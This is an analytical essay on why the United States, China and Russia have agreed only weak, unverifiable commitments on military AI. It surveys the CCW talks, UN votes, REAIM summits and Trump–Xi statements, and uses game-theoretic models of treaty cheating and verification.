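# Obstacles to great-power arms control on military AI

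## What is arms control, and what would it mean for military AI?

Arms control is agreement between potential enemies to limit their weapons, or how they use them, so that war becomes less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. The best-known examples are the treaties that capped US and Soviet nuclear forces from the 1970s onward. Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for tasks ranging from ordering spare parts to picking targets. The United States, China and Russia have made few promises to one another about military AI, and none that any of them can verify. Some of the reasons are specific to the technology, but others are older, and arms control of any kind is rare. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states.

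### Cooperation between enemies

The standard definition comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. Michael Krepon reprints the central passage in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). Schelling and Halperin observed that enemies usually have some interests in common. Even states that want to see each other weakened share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, holding down the cost of competing, and limiting the damage if war comes anyway. They can bargain over these things, and accepting a limit on its own army can serve a state's military interests if the matching limit on the enemy is worth more.

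This defines arms control by its goals, so the content of agreements can vary widely. Vaynman's list includes limits on the number, type and use of weapons and on where troops and weapons may go, along with measures against accidental war and surprise attack. An agreement need not shrink anyone's arsenal. Daase and Kuhn (2025), in *The Foundations of Arms Control*, note that in extreme cases it might let one side build up, within limits, to restore a balance. Donald Brennan, who edited another collection on the subject in 1961, proposed that an agreement should remove more danger than its own control measures introduce. This test applies to AI as well as it did to missiles.

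States don't need noble motives to pursue arms control. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes between states that negotiate to get rid of weapons, to secure a stable balance, or to gain an advantage. Between the world wars, the United States and Britain used naval arms control to hold Japan to six units of strength for every ten of theirs. An offer to negotiate is therefore weak evidence of peaceful intentions, and a state that refuses may only be objecting to lopsided terms.

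Enemies may need an agreement even when restraint suits them both. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz described in 1950. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both arm. Suppose a navy installs software that can find missile launchers on a neighbour's coast within minutes, and means only to protect its ships. The neighbour relies on those launchers for its defence and must now assume that it could lose them in the first hour of a war. It scatters them and lets local crews fire without waiting for headquarters, which puts the navy's ships in more danger than before.

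Neither government in this story wanted a fight, but neither could be sure that the other didn't. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, sees many features of the same problem in the AI competition between China and the United States. Daase and Kuhn argue that arms control can ease this problem by setting limits on the race and by making each side's forces and plans easier for the other to see.

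### Neighbouring terms

Disarmament means eliminating weapons, or at least a whole type of them. Its supporters tend to see weapons and arms races as themselves a cause of war, while arms controllers worry about imbalances and the temptation to strike first. Diplomats blur the distinction between disarmament and arms control. According to the encyclopedia American Foreign Relations, the United Nations uses "disarmament" for everything from small confidence-building steps to the abolition of all arms, so a government that praises disarmament in Geneva may have in mind only a small step, such as a telephone hotline.

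Non-proliferation means preventing more actors from acquiring a weapon. The states that already have it agree not to spread it, but accept no limit on their own stocks.

The rules of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law, limit how force may be used and which weapons are allowed in combat. They are older than arms control theory. States outlawed explosive bullets in 1868, the use of chemical and biological weapons in 1925 and blinding lasers in 1995. The purpose of the rules is to spare people once a war has started, and they apply to strong and weak armies alike without trying to balance one against the other. The rules of war and arms control overlap, and Daase and Kuhn use "humanitarian arms control" for treaties that ban a weapon because of the suffering it causes.

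The overlap matters because most diplomacy on autonomous weapons has taken place in a rules-of-war forum, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Delegates there argue mainly about civilians, legal responsibility and human judgement. They seldom officially discuss whether a limit would leave China or the United States stronger, though they almost certainly have it in mind.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that makes states less likely to misread each other but does not limit weapons. Typical examples are hotlines, advance notice of exercises and invitations to observe manoeuvres. The UN disarmament office (UNODA) uses the term more broadly. Its *Military confidence building measures* also lists restrictions on the number and type of weapons in use, which count as arms control under the narrower definition.

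### Binding promises and checkable ones

A treaty legally binds a state, usually after its legislature has approved the text, whereas a state that breaks a political declaration risks only its reputation. Governments often prefer declarations because, as Daase and Kuhn explain, declarations are quick to conclude, avoid a ratification fight at home, and are easy to leave if conditions change. But they give partners no legal basis for demanding compliance.

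Verification means checking whether another party is keeping an agreement, whether through satellites, exchanges of data or inspectors on the ground. An agreement can be legally binding without it, or have it without being legally binding. The 1925 treaty banning the use of chemical and biological weapons had no verification, while the Vienna Document of 1990, a political agreement, gave states across Europe the right to inspect one another's military activities. So even if states agreed to a "legally binding instrument" on military AI, the phrase that dominates the Geneva debate, they might still be unable to detect a breach.

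Even thorough verification cannot give certainty, though it makes secret cheating harder and more expensive. It also poses a risk to the inspected state, because inspectors may learn things that the agreement does not cover. Vaynman quotes US Secretary of State George Shultz weighing this risk in 1988, when American officials had to decide how intrusive inspections should be, knowing that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to the United States.

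### What military AI covers

Much military AI is not a weapon. Decision-support software, for example, analyzes satellite images, intercepted messages and sensor data, then suggests a target or a course of action, and a person decides. Because that person may have only a few seconds and a strong habit of trusting the software, the distinction between advice and decision is less clear than it sounds.

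An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats took years to agree on even this much. On 4 September 2026, the CCW's group of governmental experts adopted by consensus a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before adoption that the whole description depends on what a system is capable of doing, regardless of what its designers built it for.

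Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), finds this wording very broad. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and a launcher in range may fire. The combination can change with every engagement. Sari argues that the description, read literally, could cover a sensor merely because it might supply data to such a chain.

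Human control is the requirement that a person make or approve a decision to use force, and states disagree on what satisfies it. One open question is whether an officer who approves a list of target types in the morning controls the strike that a drone makes that afternoon. In September, Türkiye stated for the record that it does not read the experts' text as requiring constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and "context-appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways.

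Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems through which a state orders nuclear weapons to be used or withheld. States could use AI well before the launch order, for example to determine whether a radar track is a missile. Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, of the two leading AI powers, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xiao regards this as a valuable precedent, though it is a political promise with no means of verification.

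Cyber operations use software to break into, spy on or disable an opponent's networks, and AI can speed up the search for flaws and the attack itself. Cyber weapons consist of code and knowledge, and they lose much of their value once the other side has seen them.

All of these rest on general-purpose models, the large AI systems that companies sell for writing, programming and analysis. An army can use the same model to summarise intelligence reports or draft options for a commander. Such models are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A limit on the models themselves would therefore affect hospitals and banks as well as armies. If states limited only one weapon instead, the underlying capability would remain.

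### One drone, four agreements

Suppose two rival powers each own thousands of attack drones that carry a camera and a small warhead. Pilots normally fly them by radio. When jamming cuts the link, crews switch to onboard software that can recognise armoured vehicles, choose one and steer the drone into it.

A hotline would require the least from the states involved. They would need a secure line between military headquarters, duty officers with the authority to speak, and an agreed procedure for incidents. If a drone crossed a border and hit the wrong truck, the state that owned it could explain that nobody had ordered the strike. The states would not have to define autonomy or open their hangars to inspection. But a hotline would not require them to give up any drones, and the officer who answered a call would still have to decide whether to believe the caller.

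A rule on use would leave the drones in service and restrict what crews may do with them. Like the 2025 draft, it might limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system may make on its own, and require a way to deactivate the system in time. It might permit this drone's autonomous mode only against military vehicles, inside a marked area, for thirty minutes. Each army would have to write those limits into its software, train its crews and investigate violations. The rival would see very little of this. A drone that dives on a tank looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved the strike, so proof of a breach would probably have to come from the attacker's own records.

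A ban on the capability would forbid the autonomous mode itself. Daase and Kuhn call such limits qualitative because they apply to a property of a weapon. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and a rival can observe a missile's range in flight tests. But a software update can add autonomy without changing anything on the outside of a weapon. Both powers would have to delete the targeting software from every drone and, to prove they had complied, show that no copy remained on a server. Few governments would welcome that inspection. Türkiye stated in September that nothing in the experts' text obliges states to share source code or training data.

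The parties to a ban would also need to agree on which behaviour it covered. The chair distinguished between a machine choosing its own targets within a class and a machine attacking a particular formation that the crew have already picked out. This drone could attack either way, so a test of capability would count it as autonomous even on days when its crew used only the more restrained setting. The ban would also need an exception for the guns that several navies have for decades allowed to fire automatically at incoming missiles.

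A numerical cap would let each side keep a fixed quantity. The model is New START, the US–Russian treaty whose term ended in February 2026, which allowed each country 700 deployed delivery vehicles and 1,550 deployed warheads. Silos, bombers and submarines are large and few, and each side could monitor many of them with national technical means, its own satellites and other sensors. To cap autonomous drones, the parties would first have to declare their stocks and then find a way to tell an autonomous drone from a remotely piloted one with an identical airframe. Daase and Kuhn write that autonomous functions "are intangible and cannot be counted". Negotiators could instead cap all attack drones above a certain weight, which would be easier to count. But that would restrict many weapons that are not a concern and give an advantage to whoever built the best drone just under the threshold. In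 a war that uses up thousands of drones, the declared figures would also be out of date within days.

### Whose consent counts

Many countries build or buy weapons with autonomous functions. The United States and China matter most for AI because they lead in developing it. Russia has a nuclear arsenal comparable to the American one, has fought a drone war in Ukraine since 2022, and is a party to the CCW.

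The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. More than 100 states are pressing for a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. Their support was not enough to open treaty negotiations in November 2026. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, as Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, and the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status is unsettled.

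The majority could write a treaty in another forum, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. Most countries joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but the United States, China and Russia stayed out and kept their mines. After Russia invaded Ukraine, governments near the Russian border began to reconsider a ban that did not bind Russia, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland withdrew.

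## What have the great powers agreed on military AI?

The United States, China and Russia have accepted several texts on military AI since 2019, none of them legally binding. The clearest is the Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 on human control over nuclear weapons. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi made the broadest commitment in Shenzhen in November 2026, when they pledged to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's official account of that meeting does not mention the pledge.

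The table lists the main texts, how each power responded, and what a rival could check. A dialogue or a hotline is slightly easier to check than a principle, because each side can at least see whether the other attends the talks or answers the call.

| Text | Legal force | United States | China | Russia | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles, 2019 | Political | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Nothing |
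| REAIM call to action, 2023 | Political | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited | Nothing |
| US Political Declaration, 2023 | Political | Author | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Nothing |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | Political | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Not invited | Nothing |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear use, 2024 | Political | Agreed | Agreed | Not a party | Nothing |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2024 | Recommendation | For | For | Against | Nothing |
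| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Recommendation | Against | Abstained | Against | Nothing |
| REAIM text, 2026 | Political | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Nothing |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Political | Agreed | Agreed | Not a party | Whether the other side attends or answers |
| CCW decision to "elaborate" an instrument, November 2026 | Procedural | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Whether talks take place |
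| Trump–Xi pledge on military decisions, November 2026 | Oral, as Bessent described it | Agreed | Not confirmed in its official account | Not a party | Nothing |

### The Geneva talks

Parties to the CCW first met to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles by consensus, so all three powers accepted them. The principles affirm that the rules of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. But the rules of war already applied, and the principles do not identify any weapon a state must give up or set a minimum level of human control.

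The 128 parties have since argued about whether to go further, and most want a binding treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel oppose one because they say existing humanitarian law is sufficient, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, a Reuters report published just before the November conference (Le Poidevin, 2026). Existing law already requires an army to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to call off an attack that would harm civilians excessively. American diplomats have been willing to write down how those duties apply to autonomous weapons. In 2023 the United States and several allies proposed draft articles that would forbid weapons incapable of complying with the law, though such weapons were already illegal.

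China's position sounds more favourable to a ban. In 2018 its delegates said they supported prohibiting the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. A 2022 Chinese working paper described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as those that are lethal, operate without any human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn on their own in ways that exceed human expectations. Most readers take the paper to mean that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. On that reading, an attack drone that its crew can recall would be acceptable, and the ban would cover few if any weapons that armies now want.

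At the conference in November 2026, the majority began by proposing to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states wanted to finish in one year. According to Løvold, who favours a treaty, the proposal was weakened over five days. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, and by Thursday evening delegates had put all the operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday a new draft suggested a "framework protocol", a term few people in the room seemed to understand.

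The majority made its largest concessions overnight. The protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", which left its legal status to be decided later. At about 2 a.m. the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 both were gone. The second objection seems odd, because the CCW's full title is the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons.

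The word "negotiate" would have committed the parties to bargaining over an agreed text, which many of them would have taken to mean a treaty. They can "elaborate" an instrument for years, and the result can still be a set of guidelines.

Løvold blames both the United States and Russia. Both had weakened the text during the week, as they had the experts' report in September. But by Løvold's account the last objections came from Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. Because the delegates met behind closed doors, outsiders cannot tell whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock draft if Russia had. China did not block the final decision either, and like the other two it can veto whatever comes next, including any decision to make the instrument binding.

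### Votes in New York

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions on these subjects are only recommendations. The votes are useful mainly as a record of where governments stand.

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted for it, China abstained and Russia voted against. The resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution passed a year later by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and set up informal consultations in New York.

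In December 2025 the Assembly urged the CCW's experts to finish the elements of an instrument, with future negotiations in mind. The vote was 164 to 6, with China among the 7 abstentions. Russia voted no, and this time so did the United States, along with Belarus, Burundi, Israel and North Korea. A new administration had taken office in Washington since the earlier votes, but that may not fully explain the US shift, because the resolutions had also moved closer to a treaty.

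Russia was more isolated when the subject was military AI in general. In December 2024 the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asked governments for their views on its risks and benefits. The resolution passed by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it. It is one of the few texts on military AI that the United States and China have both supported, but it appears to affect few, if any, military programmes in either country.

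### Summits and the US declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. These summits cover all military uses of AI, including logistics and intelligence, whereas the CCW talks concern only weapons.

The texts from the REAIM summits are not binding, and support for them among the leading AI powers has fallen. At the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" on responsible use. The hosts had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States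 nor China was among them. That text called for measures such as clear chains of command, risk assessments, and testing, and it let governments withhold information for reasons of national security.

The United States also used the Hague summit to launch the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and published a revised version in November 2023. States that endorse the declaration promise to review new systems for legality, have senior officials oversee the most serious applications, train users, test systems throughout their life cycles, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each government judges its own compliance. Fifty-eight states, many of them American allies and partners, had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. Without them, the declaration is closer to a code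 of conduct among friendly states than to arms control, though its drafters hoped that rivals would eventually join.

The February draft called on states to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. The November version omits this sentence without giving a reason. Most likely, the United States wanted more signatures. Almost all the countries it hoped to recruit have no nuclear weapons, and some support a treaty to ban them altogether, so they would have had little reason to endorse a sentence about how to order a nuclear strike. American policy probably hadn't changed, because the United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in a joint paper in 2022, and Biden returned to the subject with Xi a year after the cut.

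### The Biden–Xi talks

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the only session held under Biden. The American side raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to American technology restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no second meeting.

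The presidents got further when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreed that states should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included the statement on nuclear weapons in their own accounts of the meeting, which makes it the firmest statement on military AI that the two countries share.

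The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the actions that inform it, which the sentence Washington cut from its earlier declaration did cover. Those actions would include analyzing radar and satellite data. A president who ordered a launch because of a false alarm from an AI system would therefore not violate the Lima statement.

### Trump and Xi in Beijing and Washington

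Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. At the first meeting, in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, they adopted the phrase "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, "strategic stability" means a condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first or race for advantage. The Beijing phrase applies the term to the whole relationship, including trade, so it implies no particular limit on weapons. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure how much to expect from the new consultation channels.

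The September summit in Washington produced a text on AI, which officials had prepared in talks mainly about trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the AI discussions were part of economic consultations just before Xi's visit. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Bessent used those meetings to press for an incident channel. Each government published its own version of the text after the summit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages, which match almost clause for clause.

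| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese government text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
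| Limits on military AI | None in this passage | None in this passage |

The two texts clearly come from one negotiated draft and differ little in substance, but they use different names for the technology. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Chinese officials still used "AI" in their text, as did Xinhua, the state news agency, in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). If the American description is accurate, Beijing did not apply the agreement even in the document announcing the deal. The matter is trivial in itself, but it is a reason for caution about any other joint position that only one government has reported.

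Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz found it unclear what kind of event would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the United States had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Such incidents might include a cyberattack by an AI system or the theft of a powerful model, but it is unclear whether they would include a military drone that crosses a border by mistake.

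The two countries have been working on a separate arrangement for accidents between their armed forces. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the Chinese foreign ministry announced in September that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The ministry's one-page statement gave few details. An officer dealing with a stray autonomous drone could therefore have two communication lines available, without a published rule on which to use.

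Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Trump expressed reluctance to add guardrails because the United States might lose its lead. China was more positive, at least in public, and described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Neither government presented the September agreement as a limit on weapons.

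### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Treasury Secretary Bessent described the result on CNBC the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he counts the agreement on military AI among the trip's main achievements.

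Bessent described the agreement in three ways during the interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The three versions would have very different effects. Suppose a general orders an offensive in which two thousand drones choose their own targets. This satisfies the third version, because the general launched the operation. It satisfies the second if only the offensive as a whole counts as a major military action, but not if each drone strike does. The first seems to require a person to be involved every time a drone picks a target, which would rule out autonomous weapons as the CCW's experts describe them. If Trump and Xi agreed to that, they went further than either government has been willing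 to go in Geneva. It seems much more likely that they meant something like the third version, which any modern army could easily accept.

"Involved" is also a weak word, because it could describe a person who watches a screen and can press a stop button, or the engineer who wrote the software. The Lima statement used "human control", which is also vague but suggests that the human makes the decision.

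The Chinese account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government published on its website. It contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The sentence does not mention armed forces, weapons or military operations.

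A line-by-line comparison gives the following result:

| Point | Bessent, 20 November | Xinhua, 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who took the position | Trump and Xi agreed on it | Xi said it |
| Subject | Military decisions and operations | The safety risks of AI in general |
| Role of humans | "Involved" | In "control" |
| Scope | "Any" decision in one version, "major" actions in others | AI "always" |
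| Form | An agreement already reached | Something the two countries should do |

Beijing's account therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the pledge, since a leader who wants all AI under human control presumably wants military AI under human control too. Official summaries of such meetings are short and selective, and the Chinese side may have chosen to leave the point out. But the same account reports that the two sides "agreed to map out an action plan" for their relationship, while it presents the remark on AI only as Xi's view. Beijing also published the nuclear sentence itself in 2024. The simplest reading is that the two presidents discussed human control in general terms and Bessent later made the conversation sound more definite, though Xi may have agreed to more than Beijing wanted to print.

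*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had yet explained how the commitment would work. Without a shared text, an American diplomat who accused China of breaking the pledge would first have to prove what China had agreed to.

### Did the AI exchange take place?

The September texts promised another exchange on AI by, or in, November. In prepared remarks for a speech he gave in New York on 10 November, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. He also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment "firmly in command".

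A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks had yet to take place. Xinhua's account of 19 November mentions no session of the dialogue, though Xi's call to strengthen communication on AI would have been a natural place for it. In Reuters' report of his CNBC remarks, Bessent discussed what the presidents had agreed but did not describe a meeting of officials.

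There is no clear public evidence that the exchange took place. The governments may have held it quietly, or they may think the presidents' conversation met the deadline. The second possibility would fit Bessent's speech, but the presidents also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran in that hour, so they would have had little time to compare methods for testing AI models.

The incident channel, which Trump and Xi agreed to in September, is in a similar state. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were still setting it up, according to the version of the speech in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders expect to meet again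 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

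## Why do rivals so rarely agree to limit weapons?

The great powers have made only weak promises on military AI, as arms control theorists would expect. Rivals often fail to agree on limits they both want, because each fears that the other will cheat and neither wants to let in the inspectors who could check for cheating.

### Temptation and reassurance

Explanations usually start with the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to build a new weapon or hold back. The table shows what each outcome is worth, first to A and then to B.

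| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and only 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and nothing by holding back. So whatever B does, A does better by building, and B can reason the same way. Both build and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Exchanging promises beforehand doesn't help, because promises don't change the payoffs.

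Repetition can change the result. Suppose the two states face this choice every year, with no known end, and value next year's payoff at nine-tenths of this year's. Each holds back until it catches the other building, and then builds forever. If both hold back, each gets 3 a year, worth 30 in total. A state that builds and is caught at once gets 4 this year and 1 in every later year, worth 13 in total. The mathematician John Nash saw early on that this strategy could sustain cooperation, provided that the players don't know which round will be the last. If they did, neither would have a reason to hold back in the final year, and so neither would have one in the year before it.

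The strategy also depends on detection. If a secret programme has a 5% chance of being discovered each year, cheating is worth about 31 points, which is more than complying is worth, but at 10% its value falls to about 26, which is less. Such a low chance of detection is enough only because cheating in this game gains just one extra point a year. If the secret weapon could win the whole contest, there would be no later rounds in which to punish the cheat.

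If building alone is worth 2 instead of 4 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each state now prefers to hold back as long as the other does, but will still build if it expects the other to. With these payoffs, it should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. Neither side wants to cheat, so reassurance may be enough. A hotline or an invitation to watch an exercise could help, whereas in the one-off prisoner's dilemma they would achieve nothing.

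Governments can't see each other's payoffs, so two states in a stag hunt may both believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) used the prisoner's dilemma to work out when restraint becomes more likely. The chances improve when a state loses little if a rival exploits it and gains little by exploiting the rival, when both sides benefit greatly from mutual restraint and do badly if both arm, and when each expects the other to cooperate. A government that believes AI could decide its next war will expect to lose a great deal if a rival exploits its restraint.

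### Why not let the inspectors in?

A state could end its rival's fear of cheating by giving it enough access to check for itself, so that fear alone can't explain why agreements are so rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom give this access because of a transparency–security trade-off: inspections open enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that an enemy can use. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns its layout.

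The model has two states, a monitoring state (A) and an arming state (B), which must divide a prize worth 1 in every period. In each period, A either offers B a share or chooses "conflict", which covers war, sanctions and an arms race. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. If B accepts, it decides whether to arm in secret. Arming is costly and may fail, but if it succeeds, B becomes stronger and can demand a larger share from then on.

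If rivals A and B make no deal, B arms and keeps inspectors out, and A either tolerates this or chooses conflict. Both outcomes waste resources. In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A rewards it with a larger share. Coe and Vaynman distinguish a "closed" deal, in which A must rely on its own spies and satellites, from an "open" deal, in which B cooperates with monitoring, for example by admitting inspectors.

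Proposition 2 of the paper gives the condition for a closed deal:

δ[λ + τ_c(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W_n^B − V_p^B)

The right-hand side is B's expected gain from one period of cheating. The left-hand side is its expected loss, which is the reward for good behaviour multiplied by the chance that A finds out. The values in this table are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
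| δ | Weight that both states give to the next period relative to this one | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret arming succeeds | 0.1 |
| k | Cost to B of trying to arm for one period | 0.1 |
| τ_c | Chance per period that A detects B's arming without B's cooperation | To be found |
| W_n^B | Value of conflict to B once it has the new weapon | 6 |
| W_c^B | Value of conflict to B without the new weapon and closed to inspectors | 3 |
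| W_c^A | Value of conflict to A in that same situation | 6.6 |
| V_p^A, V_p^B | What A and B get if the deal collapses | 6.6 and 3 |
| S | Surplus: what the deal saves, or 1/(1 − δ) − V_p^A − V_p^B | 0.4 |

Rivals A and B are dividing a prize of 1 per period. Each later period counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, so the prize is worth 10 in total. Without a deal, B would arm, because the expected benefit of one attempt (0.9 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.27) exceeds the 0.1 it uses up. If A tolerated B's repeated attempts, they would use up about 0.53 on average, leaving 9.47 to share. But A can get 6.6 from conflict, and B will not settle for less than 3. Together they require 9.6, more than the 9.47 available, so the result is conflict. This destroys 0.4, which a deal would save.

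B gains −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (6 − 3), or 0.17, from one period of cheating. The expected penalty is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ_c) × 0.4, or 0.036 + 0.324τ_c. The penalty outweighs the gain only if τ_c is at least 0.41, meaning that A's satellites and spies would catch secret arming in at least 41% of periods. The two states can then make a deal without inspections. If A is less likely to catch secret arming, B can't credibly promise to hold back. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum value of τ_c the transparency requirement.

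The minimum amount of monitoring an agreement needs depends on what the states are trying to limit. They need more if cheating would succeed faster or make more difference once it succeeded. A cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because one hidden bomb matters much more when the other side has none. Monitoring is also harder when a weapon resembles something civilian. For example, Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar power.

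### The price of inspections

Suppose A's own intelligence would catch B in only 20% of periods. Inspectors could raise that to 60%, which looks like more than enough. But they would also learn things that help A in a conflict. Write W_o^A for the value of conflict to A once B has opened up. By Proposition 3, an open deal must pass a version of the same test against cheating, and must also satisfy this condition:

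1 + δW_o^A − k + δ[λW_n^B + (1 − λ)V_c^B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here V_c^B is what B gets without a deal, 3 in this example. The condition adds up what the two states could get by walking away. A could attack using what its inspectors had learned, while B could expel the inspectors and start arming openly. If the two options together are worth more than the whole prize, no division of it will keep both states in the deal.

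With the same numbers, the condition becomes 3.87 + 0.9W_o^A ≤ 10, so the security requirement is that W_o^A can't exceed 6.81. A's prospects were 6.6 without inspections, so an improvement of about 3% is enough to break the agreement, however good the inspectors are at detecting violations.

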